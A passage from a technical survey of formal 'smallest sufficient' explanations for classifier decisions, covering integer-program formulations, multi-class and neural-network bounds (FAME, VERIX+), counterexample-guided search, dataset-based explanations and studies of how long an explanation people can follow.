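Fernandes and Rocha suggest that MINABRO is faster because it calls the solver once, while AbLinRO calls it for every feature. AbLinRO's times support part of this explanation. Over all ten datasets, including classified cases, it took between 26 and 86 milliseconds per feature, and this time hardly depended on the number of features, which ranged from 4 to 60. Since the linear programs get larger as features are added, most of the time was probably fixed overhead for each call, such as setting up the problem and passing it to the solver. The time per feature was also nearly constant in the earlier tests, at 10 to 21 milliseconds.

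The number of queries explains only part of the difference. For a rejected Banknote case, AbLinRO makes at most eight queries, which take about 30 milliseconds each. MINABRO makes one query through the same interface, PuLP, and takes 1.47 milliseconds in total. Its query should be at least as hard, because solving an integer program normally involves solving at least one linear program of similar size. On the nine smaller datasets, MINABRO was 6 to 20 times faster after allowing for the number of queries.

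MINABRO's times are also puzzling. Classified Banknote cases took 1.38 milliseconds, though they only require sorting four numbers. Building and solving an integer program for the rejected cases apparently added only 0.09 milliseconds. The two methods may have called the solver in different ways, or the timer may have left out part of the work. Fernandes and Rocha have published their code, so timing each solver call separately could settle the question. On MNIST, the number of calls is enough to explain the difference between MINABRO and AbLinRO. AbLinRO's queries took at least 41 milliseconds each, and it may have made as many as 1,568 of them.

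AbLinRO doesn't need a solver in these tests because each feature's domain is independent of the others. A program can keep running totals of the two worst-case bounds, s_max and s_min. Freeing a feature adds its upper gain to s_max and subtracts its lower gain from s_min, and the program undoes the step if either bound crosses a threshold.

Apart from rounding and exact ties, this returns the same explanation as AbLinRO if it goes through the features in the same order. For a rejected MNIST image, it takes 784 steps of a few additions and comparisons each, which a modern processor can do in well under a millisecond. Fernandes and Rocha didn't test this version, so their results show that MINABRO is faster than deletion with a solver, but not that it is faster than deletion without one.

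The same applies to classified cases, where AbLinRO still calls the solver and MINABRO uses a sorting method adapted from Marques-Silva and colleagues.

Rounding up the linear relaxation would be another useful baseline for rejected cases, since it gives at most one feature more than the minimum. On MNIST, the average would be at most 534 pixels instead of 533. Comparing MINABRO with this method and with solver-free deletion would show how much time it takes to guarantee the minimum size.

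## How does the program change for many classes and for neural networks?

A classifier with more than two classes usually computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. A sufficient set must keep the predicted class ahead of every other class, so with K classes the program has K − 1 constraints. Neural network classifiers choose a class in the same way, but their scores aren't linear functions of the features, so the constraints must use linear bounds.

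### One constraint for each rival

Let c be the predicted class and r a rival. The lead of c over r is d_r(x) = s_c(x) − s_r(x). If both scores are linear, so is the lead, and its weight for each feature is the difference between the two classes' weights. Let q_rj be the lower gain of feature j for this lead, and let d_r,min(∅) be the lowest possible lead with every feature free. The program is

minimize Σ z_j

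subject to Σ q_rj z_j > −d_r,min(∅) for every rival r

with every z_j equal to 0 or 1.

The rivals may come closest to winning at different inputs, but each of these inputs is possible, so the feasible points are still exactly the sufficient sets. (If the predicted class wins ties, ≥ replaces >.)

For example, suppose three classes have the following weights, with constants of 0 for A, 1.5 for B and 0.5 for C. Every feature has the domain [0, 4].

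| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed value | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Weight for A | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Weight for B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Weight for C | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gain against B | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Gain against C | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

The scores are 20, 14.5 and 13.5, so the classifier predicts A, with a lead of 5.5 over B and 6.5 over C. The gains against each rival total 11, so with every feature free the leads could fall to −5.5 and −4.5. The constraints are

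6z1 + 4z2 + z3 > 5.5

z1 + 4z2 + 6z3 > 4.5

Feature 1 alone rules out B, the runner-up, but not C. Feature 3 alone rules out C but not B. The smallest explanations are {1, 2} and {1, 3}.

The program should bound the lead rather than each score separately. With {1, 3} fixed, A's lead over B never falls below 1.5, so B can't overtake A. A's score can fall to 12 and B's can rise to 18.5, but not at the same time, because A's score is lowest when features 2 and 4 are 0 and B's is highest when they are 4. A method that compared these separate bounds would reject {1, 3} and need three features, {1, 2, 3}.

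### Three classes are already hard

A linear classifier with a reject option can be written as a three-class classifier in which class +1 has the score s(x) − t+, class −1 has the score t− − s(x), and rejection has a constant score of 0. Rejection then has the highest score exactly when s(x) lies between the thresholds. Finding a smallest explanation is therefore NP-hard with three classes, even if all the scores are linear.

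The bounds for two limits extend to K classes, where each of the K − 1 rival classes adds one limit. Sorting the features separately for each rival gives the fewest features needed to rule out that rival, and the largest of these K − 1 numbers is a lower bound on the minimum explanation size. Rounding up the fractional values in the solution of the linear relaxation gives an explanation with at most K − 2 more features than the minimum, or 8 more for ten classes.

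### Regression with a tolerance

A regression model predicts a number, so an explanation has to specify how far that number may move. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) requires the prediction to stay within a tolerance δ of its original value. For a linear model, this is the two-limit program with limits s(x) − δ and s(x) + δ.

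The five-feature example already has this form, because its score of 0 is halfway between the limits of ±8.2. If we treat it as a regression problem with a tolerance of 8.2, the smallest explanation is still {2, 3}. With a tolerance of 5, it would be {1, 2, 3}.

The problem is no easier when both limits are equally far from the score. In the partition proof, setting M = 2S/m makes the two distances equal, and adding a large enough constant to every integer beforehand ensures that M is larger than all of them.

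In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan and colleagues state that moving to regression or to several outputs doesn't change the complexity of their explanation problems, except for those involving SHAP, a type of feature-importance score. This is true of checking whether a given set is sufficient, but it can't be true of finding the smallest sufficient set unless P = NP, because sorting solves the problem with one limit and the problem with two limits is NP-hard.

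### Additive models with many classes

An additive model with several classes has a separate curve for each feature and class. For a given rival class, a feature's gain is the largest possible drop in the difference between the predicted class's curve and the rival's. These gains go into the same program as before.

If the curves are neural networks, a verifier may be able to give only a range for each gain. Refaeli and colleagues handle such ranges in two-class models by solving two integer programs, one with optimistic values and one with pessimistic values. The pessimistic solution is always sufficient, and no sufficient set can be smaller than the optimistic solution. If the two have the same size, the pessimistic solution is a smallest explanation. When features interact, these results apply to a stricter definition of sufficiency. The same approach would work for more than two classes,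 with one constraint per rival class.

### Linear bounds for a neural network

A typical neural network alternates linear steps with a nonlinear function, most often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. If the features can vary only within a neighborhood of the input, one can compute a range [l, u] for the number a that enters each ReLU. When the range is entirely positive or entirely negative, ReLU is linear on it. Otherwise its output lies on or below the line u(a − l)/(u − l), which connects its values at the two ends of the range, and on or above lines such as 0 and a.

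CROWN, a widely used bounding method, starts from the rival's lead over the predicted class, which is a linear function of the last hidden layer. It replaces each ReLU with its upper bounding line if the ReLU's weight is positive and with a lower bounding line if the weight is negative. This gives a linear function of the previous layer, and repeating the step back to the input gives a linear function of the features. This final function is an upper bound on the rival's lead for every input in the neighborhood.

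Suppose the predicted class always scores 1.2 and its only rival scores ReLU(x1 + x2). The input is (0, 0), and each feature can vary between −1 and 1. The sum x1 + x2 then ranges from −2 to 2, and the upper line is 0.5(x1 + x2) + 1. The rival's lead is therefore at most

0.5x1 + 0.5x2 − 0.2.

At the input, this bound is −0.2, although the true lead is −1.2. Freeing either feature could raise the bound by 0.5, to 0.3, so the bound rules out the rival only if both features are fixed. But fixing one is enough, because the rival's score can then reach only 1.

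### A budget for each rival

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, use these bounds to decide which features to free. FAME stands for Formal Abstract Minimal Explanations. Each rival r has a budget B_r, which is how far the bound on its lead is below zero at the input. Each feature j has a cost c_rj, the most that moving the feature within its neighborhood can raise that bound. With y_j = 1 for a free feature, the program is

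maximize Σ y_j

subject to Σ c_rj y_j ≤ B_r for every rival r

with every y_j equal to 0 or 1.

This is a multidimensional knapsack problem, in which every item uses several capacities at once. For a linear classifier, the bounds are exact, and the problem is the same as the earlier program with y_j = 1 − z_j, apart from ties.

The remaining features always form a sufficient set. If the free features stay within every budget, the bound on each rival's lead stays at or below zero, and the true lead can't be higher than the bound. (A total exactly equal to a budget would allow a tie, although FAME's definition requires the predicted class to stay strictly ahead. A strict inequality would fix this.)

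But even the best solution to the knapsack problem may give a set larger than the network's true minimum. The solver frees as many features as the bounds can certify, and loose bounds certify too few. In the two-feature example, the budget is 0.2 and freeing either feature requires 0.5, so the best solution frees nothing. If a bound is so loose that it is positive at the input itself, the budget is negative and the solver can't free any feature.

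*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the network differently, by merging neurons that behave alike and tracking the resulting error, but has the same limitation. A sufficient set for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original, but a set that is subset-minimal for the smaller network may contain features that the original doesn't need. The method therefore restores the network in stages, shrinking the explanation until it is subset-minimal for the original network.

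Finding the smallest explanation of a neural network's decision is much harder. The problem is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, and most researchers believe such problems are harder than NP-complete ones (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026, *Unifying Formal Explanations*). Exact methods have to search through counterexamples instead of solving one integer program.

### The greedy rule

Boumazouza and colleagues also propose a greedy method for the knapsack problem. For each feature, it finds the largest share of any rival's budget that freeing the feature would use. It then goes through the features from the smallest such share to the largest, freeing each one that still fits within every budget.

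Their example has three features and two rivals, with budgets of 10 and 20:

| Feature | Cost against rival 1 | Cost against rival 2 | Shares of the budgets | Worst share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 20%, 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 70%, 20% | 70% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 30%, 15% | 30% |

Feature 3 has the smallest worst share, so the method frees it first. It frees feature 1 next, which raises the totals to 5 and 11, within both budgets. Freeing feature 2 as well would raise the first total to 12, above the budget of 10, so feature 2 stays fixed. The explanation is {2}, and no smaller one is possible under these bounds because freeing all three features would exceed the first budget.

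The rule also finds the smallest explanation in the five-feature example, where five other greedy rules failed. Both budgets there are 8.2. The rule frees features 4, 5 and 1, which brings both totals to 8, and leaves {2, 3} fixed.

The rule can still fix more features than necessary, because it prefers features that use the two budgets evenly. Suppose both budgets are 10 and freeing three features would use (6, 6), (7, 0) and (0, 7) respectively. The rule frees the first feature, after which neither of the others fits, so two stay fixed. Freeing the other two instead would leave only one fixed.

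### The exact solver against the greedy method

Boumazouza and colleagues compared the greedy method with an exact solver on four small networks, using the same linear bounds for both methods. Two networks classify handwritten digits from MNIST, and two classify the ten most common traffic signs in the GTSRB dataset. Each pair has one fully connected network (FC) and one convolutional network (CNN). Each input value could change by up to 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for GTSRB. Out of 100 images per dataset, the averages include only those whose class could change within these limits.

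| Network | Features fixed, solver | Features fixed, greedy | Difference | Time, solver | Time, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 441.05 | 448.37 | 7.32 | 4.40 s | 0.35 s |
| MNIST-CNN | 181.24 | 190.29 | 9.05 | 5.59 s | 0.51 s |
| GTSRB-FC | 236.85 | 243.18 | 6.33 | 9.68 s | 0.97 s |
| GTSRB-CNN | 372.66 | 379.34 | 6.68 | 12.45 s | 1.35 s |

The greedy method was roughly 9 to 12 times faster, but its explanations were 2% to 5% larger. Boumazouza and colleagues describe the difference in size as fewer than 9 features on average, though it was slightly more for MNIST-CNN.

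Rounding up the linear relaxation would be a strong alternative. All four networks have ten classes, so the rounded answer has at most 8 more features than the solver's. The greedy method's average gap on MNIST-CNN is more than 8. Its other average gaps are below 8, but the gaps for individual images may be larger. Boumazouza and colleagues didn't test rounding, so its speed on these problems is unknown.

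### Repeated rounds

Solving the knapsack problem once leaves many features fixed only because the bounds are loose. FAME tightens the bounds by letting at most m features vary at once, which narrows each neuron's range and makes the lines fit more closely. These bounds are valid for any batch of up to m free features.

In the two-feature network, setting m = 1 limits x1 + x2 to between −1 and 1. The upper line becomes 0.5(x1 + x2) + 0.5, and the bound on the rival's lead becomes 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 − 0.7. The bound can now rise by 0.7 before it reaches zero, and freeing a feature still raises it by at most 0.5, so the method can free one feature and reach the true minimum.

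In each round, FAME tries different values of m and keeps the largest batch it can free. It then recalculates the bounds, allowing the features it has already freed to vary along with up to m more. When no further batch works, it tests the remaining features individually. These are the average explanation sizes:

| Network | One round, greedy | Repeated rounds, solver | Repeated rounds, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
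| MNIST-FC | 448.37 | 229.73 | 225.14 |
| MNIST-CNN | 190.29 | 124.90 | 122.09 |
| GTSRB-FC | 243.18 | 331.84 | 332.74 |
| GTSRB-CNN | 379.34 | 322.42 | 322.42 |

On both MNIST networks, the greedy method ended with smaller explanations than the solver. This can happen because the solver finds the largest batch for the current round, not the best sequence of batches. The features freed in one round affect the bounds in the next, so a different batch, even a smaller one, may let later rounds free more features.

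The GTSRB-FC explanations grew by about 90 features with repetition, which is hard to reconcile with the method. The first round includes the option of letting all features vary, so it should free at least as many as a single round does, and later rounds only free more. The two sets of averages may therefore come from different images or settings.

### Comparison with VERIX+

VERIX+, the method of Wu and colleagues, is a faster version of deletion. It first lets each feature vary alone and calculates a lower bound on the predicted class's score. It then tries to free the features in descending order of this bound, so that those with the least effect come first. It tests half of the features together and splits the group only if the test fails. Each test checks the other classes in descending order of their scores, since the class with the second-highest score is the most likely to exceed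 the predicted class's score.

The tests use Marabou, a verifier that analyzes the network itself instead of a linear bound. If every test finishes, the explanation is subset-minimal, but as with any deletion method, its size depends on the order in which the features are tested. On GTSRB-FC, an earlier ordering based on how much the score changes when a pixel is deleted or inverted gave explanations averaging 529.4 pixels. Sorting by these bounds reduced the average to 333.6. On MNIST-FC, the average fell only from 186.7 to 179.5. Wu and colleagues suspect that the MNIST explanations were already close to the minimum.

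Boumazouza and colleagues ran VERIX+ themselves, both alone and as a final step after FAME. The table also includes the sizes from Wu and colleagues' own tests.

| Network | FAME, repeated greedy | FAME, then VERIX+ | VERIX+, rerun | VERIX+, original tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 225.14 (8.8 s) | 224.41 (13.7 s) | 280.16 (13.9 s) | 179.5 |
| MNIST-CNN | 122.09 (5.6 s) | 113.53 (33.8 s) | 159.78 (56.7 s) | 100.8 |
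| GTSRB-FC | 332.74 (5.3 s) | 332.66 (9.3 s) | 313.42 (56.2 s) | 333.6 |
| GTSRB-CNN | 322.42 (7.4 s) | 322.42 (138.1 s) | 338.28 (185.0 s) | 355.8 |

In the rerun, FAME was faster than VERIX+ on all four networks, by a factor of 25 on GTSRB-CNN, and its explanations were smaller on three. FAME can produce a smaller set despite its looser bounds because VERIX+ may stop at a large subset-minimal set.

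But the original VERIX+ study reported smaller explanations for MNIST than FAME's, even when FAME has VERIX+ as a final step. Boumazouza and colleagues used the same networks and neighborhoods as that study, so their VERIX+ results were not expected to differ so much from the original ones. The differences could come from the choice of images, the software that computed the bounds or the verifier's time limits. FAME is fairly clearly faster, but whether its explanations for MNIST are smaller depends on which VERIX+ results one uses.

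### Larger networks

Boumazouza and colleagues also tried FAME on ResNet-2B, a residual network that classifies color photographs of 1,024 pixels. VERIX+ with Marabou ran out of time or memory on this network. A single round of FAME freed about 5 pixels, while repeated rounds freed an average of 476, or 46% of the image, in about 32 minutes.

Some of these results are inconsistent. In a single round, the greedy method freed 5.53 pixels on average and the exact solver only 5.37, which is impossible if both solved the same problems to completion. The full method adds a final test of each remaining pixel, yet it freed an average of only 241. That test can only free more pixels, so this average must come from different images or settings.

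Verifiers that analyze the network itself also produce unnecessarily large explanations when they run out of time. The usual rule is to keep a feature fixed if its test doesn't finish. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) applied this rule to an MNIST network with about 230,000 ReLUs, allowing 60 seconds per test. The explanations averaged 452 of the 784 pixels and took about four hours each. The verifier found no counterexample for any of these pixels, so they were all kept only because a test had timed out.

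De Palma and colleagues propose listing such unresolved features separately and letting them vary in later tests, which makes counterexamples easier to find. On the same three images, this took about 74 minutes per image and found counterexamples for an average of 207 pixels, with another 249 unresolved. The two groups together were slightly larger than the total before, and fixing both guarantees the decision. However, if a counterexample was found while unresolved pixels also varied, the tested pixel may not be necessary once those pixels are fixed.

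## How is a smallest explanation found when the worst case has no simple formula?

The sums that give a linear score's worst-case bounds are exact only if the features vary independently. If a rule links some features, the sums can overstate the worst case. If the model isn't linear, there is often no such sum, only approximate bounds like those FAME uses for neural networks. In both cases, one can still find a smallest explanation by searching for counterexamples. A counterexample to a set of features is an allowed input that has the observed values for every feature in the set but gets a different decision.

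### When a rule links two features

Suppose features 1 and 2 in the five-feature example can't total more than 10. The rejected input (5, 1, 6, 1.5, 1.5) obeys this rule. With {1, 3} fixed, the independent bounds let feature 2 rise to 7, which gives a score of 9, above the threshold of 8.2. But feature 1 is fixed at 5, so the rule limits feature 2 to 5 and the highest possible score is 7. The lowest is −4, so {1, 3} is sufficient.

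With this rule, the upper limit no longer matters. The five features can total at most 10 + 7 + 3 + 3 = 23, so no allowed input scores above 8. A sufficient set only has to keep the score from falling below −8.2, and {3, 4} and {3, 5} do this too. There are now four explanations with two features, instead of only {2, 3}.

Ignoring the rule would still be safe, but we would miss the other three. It can also make the smallest explanation longer. Fixing feature 3 alone keeps the score between −9 and 7, which would be enough if the lower threshold were −9.5, but the program with independent bounds would still require two features.

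When the score and the rules are both linear, two linear programs give the exact worst-case scores for any one set of fixed features. But they don't give each feature a separate gain. Fixing feature 1 changes how far feature 2 can move, so the effect of fixing both isn't the sum of their separate effects.

Logical rules on the features can make it hard to check whether even one set of them is sufficient. Suppose a classifier looks only at a single yes/no feature, and a rule allows "yes" only if the other features satisfy some logical formula. For an input with the value "no", the empty set is sufficient exactly when no combination of values satisfies the formula. Deciding whether a formula can be satisfied is NP-complete.

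### Shorter explanations, but often more of them

Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, proved for yes/no features that every explanation found without the rules contains one that takes them into account. Using the rules therefore never makes the shortest explanation longer. They also showed that existing tools can handle rules if one gives every forbidden input the same decision as the input being explained. Giving them the opposite decision produces the longest explanations, because the explanations must then also rule out inputs that can't occur.

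In one test, Gorji and Rubin used a decision tree that predicts how patients recover from head injuries. Without rules, the only explanation of one prediction had four conditions, two of which excluded age groups 6 and 7. With the rule that each patient belongs to exactly one age group, "age group 1" could replace those two, leaving three conditions. The longer explanation applies to more patients, though, since it also covers groups 2 to 5. Gorji and Rubin return both because they see no general reason to prefer a shorter explanation to a more general one.

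Rules can also increase the number of explanations. For one finished game of tic-tac-toe, the decision tree's prediction had 8 explanations without rules. It had 11 with the rule that a square can't hold both marks, and 46 with the rule that the players take turns and X goes first.

Some of the extra explanations reveal little about the classifier. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, give the example of a classifier that uses only its last feature, and a rule that makes this feature 1 exactly when at least half of the others are 1. If there are 21 features and all equal 1, any ten of the first 20 guarantee the decision. This gives 184,756 explanations that leave out the only feature the classifier uses.

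Looking for the smallest explanation solves the problem in that case, because the last feature is sufficient by itself, but it doesn't always help. Suppose a classifier returns a positive answer for anyone who is a woman or is pregnant, and only women can be pregnant. For a pregnant woman, "woman" and "pregnant" are both one-feature explanations, but "woman" also applies to women who aren't pregnant.

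Cooper and Amgoud therefore propose keeping an explanation only if no other sufficient set applies to all the same allowed inputs and more. This removes "pregnant" but makes explanations harder to check. Checking that a set is sufficient is already co-NP-complete for classifiers in general, so deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Checking that no other sufficient set applies more widely is Π₂ᴾ-complete, one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy.

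### Proposals and counterexamples

The counterexample method divides the work between two programs. A small integer program proposes a set of features, and a verifier looks for a counterexample to it. Ignatiev and colleagues described this method in the same paper as the deletion method. They adapted it from an algorithm for logical formulas by Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva (2016), in *Propositional Abduction with Implicit Hitting Sets*. It works as follows:

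1. Minimize Σ z_j subject to the constraints collected so far. At first there are none, so the first proposal is the empty set.
2. Ask the verifier for an allowed input that agrees with the observed one on the proposed set but gets a different decision.
3. If there is no such input, return the proposed set.
4. Otherwise, let D be the features whose values differ between the two inputs. Add the constraint Σ_{j∈D} z_j ≥ 1 and go back to step 1.

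The new constraint requires at least one of the changed features to be fixed. A set that satisfies all the constraints is called a hitting set because it "hits" every D, meaning it contains at least one feature from each. The method is "implicit" because it works without a full list of the sets to hit.

These are possible first rounds for the example with the rule that features 1 and 2 total at most 10:

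| Round | Proposed set | Counterexample | Its score | New constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | (0, 1, 0, 1.5, 1.5) | −11 | z1 + z3 ≥ 1 |
| 2 | {1} | (5, 0, 0, 0, 1.5) | −8.5 | z2 + z3 + z4 ≥ 1 |
| 3 | {3} | (0, 0, 6, 0, 0) | −9 | z1 + z2 + z4 + z5 ≥ 1 |
| 4 | {1, 3} | none exists | | |

After the third round, no single feature satisfies all three constraints, so the next proposal has two features. The solver happens to choose {1, 3}, and the verifier finds no counterexample. If the solver had chosen {1, 2}, the verifier could have returned (5, 1, 0, 0, 0), with a score of −9, and the search would have continued.

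The verifier must enforce the rule. Otherwise it could reject {1, 3} by returning (5, 7, 6, 3, 3), which scores 9 but is impossible because the first two values total 12.

### Why the first surviving proposal is the smallest

Every sufficient set satisfies every constraint the method adds. If a set contains none of the features in D, the counterexample agrees with the observed input on the whole set but gets a different decision, so the set is not sufficient.

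The integer program therefore never excludes a sufficient set, so its minimum can't be larger than the size of the smallest sufficient set. If a proposed set has no counterexample, it is sufficient and no larger than any other sufficient set, which makes it a smallest explanation. The method always stops, because each counterexample rules out the set just proposed and there are only finitely many sets. The argument holds for any type of classifier and any form of rules.

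Each proposal's size is also a lower bound on the minimum, which is useful if the search has to stop early. If a faster method has already found a sufficient set of that size, that set is a smallest explanation and the search can end. In the example, the program with independent bounds gives {2, 3}. The three constraints show that one feature isn't enough, so {2, 3} is a smallest explanation and the fourth round is unnecessary.

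Counterexamples that change fewer features give stronger constraints. In the first round, the verifier could have returned (0, 0, 0, 0, 0), but that input changes all five features, so its constraint would only have required fixing at least one of them. One can improve a counterexample by resetting its features to their observed values one at a time, keeping each reset if the input is still allowed and the decision still differs.

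### Two constraints or half a billion

For a linear score with independent features, two constraints written in advance describe all the sufficient sets of a rejected case. The counterexample method may need far more constraints. In the earlier case of 32 features with equal gains, any 16 features guarantee a class but 15 do not, so the direct program has the single constraint Σ z_j ≥ 16.

In this case, any 16 unchanged features guarantee the decision, so a counterexample must change at least 17 features and leave at most 15 unchanged. Its constraint excludes only the sets that lie entirely within the unchanged features, which means at most one set of 15. There are 565,722,720 sets of 15, and the method has to exclude them all before it proposes a set of 16. The method is therefore best kept for problems where the worst case has no exact formula.

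### Tests on neural networks

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on neural networks with one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 ReLU neurons. Their verifier encodes the network exactly as a mixed integer program, which has both continuous and 0/1 variables. If a is the number entering a neuron, the program sets a = y − s, where y and s can't be negative, and a 0/1 variable forces one of them to be zero. The neuron's output is y. If a = 2, then y = 2 and s = 0, and if a = −1, then y = 0 and s = 1. The verifier fixes the proposed features and uses a solver to search for an input that changes the prediction.

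They used 12 datasets with 9 to 32 features and allowed 1,800 seconds to explain all the cases in a dataset. The deletion method finished on all 12, and the counterexample method on nine. These are the average results per explanation with the solver CPLEX:

| Dataset | Features | Size, deletion | Size, smallest | Time, deletion | Time, smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-cancer | 9 | 5.15 | 4.86 | 0.20 s | 0.41 s |
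| Glass | 9 | 7.82 | 7.68 | 0.15 s | 0.29 s |
| Glass2 | 9 | 5.20 | 4.51 | 0.15 s | 0.74 s |
| Cleve | 13 | 8.62 | 7.89 | 0.32 s | 5.14 s |
| Cleveland | 13 | 9.23 | 8.92 | 0.34 s | 2.03 s |
| Heart-statlog | 13 | 8.13 | 7.09 | 0.15 s | 1.01 s |
| Voting | 16 | 4.56 | 3.46 | 0.13 s | 0.25 s |
| Hepatitis | 19 | 11.42 | 9.39 | 0.06 s | 2.89 s |
| Spect | 22 | 7.31 | 6.44 | 0.07 s | 0.67 s |

The smallest explanations were 2% to 24% shorter than those found by deletion and took about 2 to 48 times as long to find. The slowest case took 39 seconds, on the Cleve dataset, where deletion took at most 0.6 seconds.

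On the nine datasets that the counterexample method finished, its explanations contained 52.6% of the features on average, compared with about 58% for deletion, a difference of between five and six percentage points. Ignatiev and colleagues report a higher average for deletion, 60.5%, because they include the three datasets that the counterexample method didn't finish. They call the overall advantage of smallest explanations "questionable" given the extra time.

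The three unfinished datasets had 14, 25 and 32 features, so the number of features isn't the only source of difficulty. The time limit was also fairly strict. The datasets had 164 to 691 cases each, which left 2.6 to 11 seconds per explanation. Some explanations in the unfinished datasets may have been easy to find.

The counterexample method didn't find a single smallest explanation within an hour for networks that tell two MNIST digits apart, with 784 input pixels and only 15 or 20 hidden neurons. Deletion took about 53 seconds per explanation on the same networks. Fernandes and Rocha's program took a fraction of a second for images of the same size, but it was explaining a linear classifier.

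Verifiers have improved since these tests. *Model-Agnostic Explanations by Consensus* (Mencía, Béjar and colleagues, 2026) states that methods reasoning about the model itself now scale about as well as methods for checking whether small changes to an input can alter a prediction. A faster verifier shortens every round of the counterexample method but doesn't necessarily reduce the number of rounds.

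### Using a dataset instead of a verifier

No verifier is needed if the guarantee only has to hold for the inputs in a dataset. Each row with a different decision is then a possible counterexample and gives one covering constraint, so all the constraints are known in advance. *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Rudin and Shaposhnik, 2023) treats this as a minimum set cover problem and finds short explanations of credit-risk models in seconds. The method needs only the model's predictions, so it works for any model.

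Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez (2025), in *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations*, proved that deciding whether such an explanation with at most k features exists is NP-complete. They still found smallest explanations for 30 datasets with 10 to 250 features, the largest with more than a million rows. The longest search took 67 seconds, not counting the time to prepare the constraints. Removing redundant constraints beforehand took more than 250 seconds for seven of the datasets, and almost nine hours for the slowest.

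A heuristic can come close to the minimum. In *Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations*, Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva (2026) first try the features that rule out the most remaining rows. Over 322 cases from 35 datasets, their explanations averaged 2.48 features, compared with 2.36 for the smallest. The heuristic took 0.11 seconds on average and about 1 second at most, while finding the smallest explanation took 1.36 seconds on average and 216 at most.

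These explanations are short partly because their guarantee is weak. In an example by Marques-Silva and colleagues, the input (1, 1, 1, 1) belongs to class 1, and the dataset has four rows of class 0: (0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Feature 1 is 0 in all four, so fixing feature 1 alone is enough to explain the decision. But if we add the row (1, 0, 1, 1) with class 0, that explanation fails and the smallest one has two features.

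Cooper and Amgoud point out that using a dataset amounts to adding a rule that no other inputs exist. This rule is usually false, so two explanations can contradict each other. In their example, a classifier that recognizes mammals might classify a mouse as a mammal "because it milks its young" and an eagle as a non-mammal "because it lays eggs". Both explanations pass the check if the dataset contains no platypus, which milks its young and lays eggs.

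Mencía and colleagues found that a dataset alone can guarantee a decision for every possible input only if it contains every combination of values that the features the explanation leaves free can take, all with the same decision. Leaving ten yes/no features free therefore requires 1,024 matching rows. In a dataset of 59 animals with 16 features, the shortest explanation that met this condition had 14 features. In a chess dataset with 3,196 rows and 36 features, the shortest had 31. Only a dataset about cars gave short explanations, with an average of 2.1 features. It contained all 1,728 possible combinations of its six features.

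## Are explanations with a worst-case guarantee small enough to use?

Many explanations with a worst-case guarantee are long. In Fernandes and Rocha's tests, the smallest explanations of rejected cases averaged about 44 of 54 features on one dataset and 533 of 784 pixels for handwritten digits. The guarantee must cover even combinations of values that may never occur, which can take many extra features. Bassan and colleagues note that critics often consider this requirement too strict. These critics would accept a few exceptions for a shorter explanation.

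### How long an explanation can people follow?

Arguments for short explanations often start from the limits of memory. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) cite classic psychological research suggesting that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory and reason about only four or five interacting variables. These limits don't directly set a maximum length for explanations, because someone reading a written list doesn't have to memorize it.

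Experiments with written rules are more relevant. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) asked 600 people to decide whether a recommendation of a meal or medicine for an imaginary alien followed from a set of rules. Each extra line of rules added three to four seconds, so ten lines took about half a minute longer than two. Participants also rated longer explanations lower, but their accuracy fell only slightly.

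Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, repeated the experiment with 900 recruits and two more tasks. This time an extra line added only about one second, while each newly defined concept added about six. Their text reports a significant effect of length only for meals, but their table has stronger evidence for medicines. Length had no significant effect on accuracy. However, the researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded more than half of the recruits, mostly for failing practice questions. People who struggle with long explanations may therefore be missing from the results.

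An abductive explanation has a simpler form than these rule sets because it is a single list of conditions. The reader doesn't have to find the line that applies and can stop checking a new case at the first mismatch, so an extra condition may take less time than an extra line. But neither study tested anything close to 44 conditions. The number of pixels is an even poorer guide to difficulty, since people looking at an image see shapes rather than hundreds of separate conditions.

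*The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to testing the effect of dropping features. About 100 participants read explanations of why a logic program had classified certain flowers, mushrooms and cacti as it did, then classified new examples themselves. Removing irrelevant details alone had no significant effect on accuracy or speed, but that group had only 15 people. Grouping similar values, such as "water or mud", improved accuracy, and participants who got both changes also answered faster than those who got the full explanation.

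People tend to prefer shorter explanations. In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), a study of automated scheduling, 64% of one group and 81% of another found the shorter of two explanations easier to understand. These experiments are a good reason to remove unnecessary features, but they don't show how long an explanation can be before it stops being useful.

### One feature instead of 251

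A probabilistic explanation is a set of features that, once fixed, preserves the decision with at least a chosen probability δ when the other features take random values. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, give an example of how much shorter it can be than an explanation with a full guarantee. Their classifier has 1,000 features, each 0 or 1. The first has weight 1,000 and the other 999 have weight 1 each. The classifier predicts class 1 if the score, which is the total weight of the features equal to 1, is at least 1,250. In the input to be explained, every feature is 1, so the score is 1,999.

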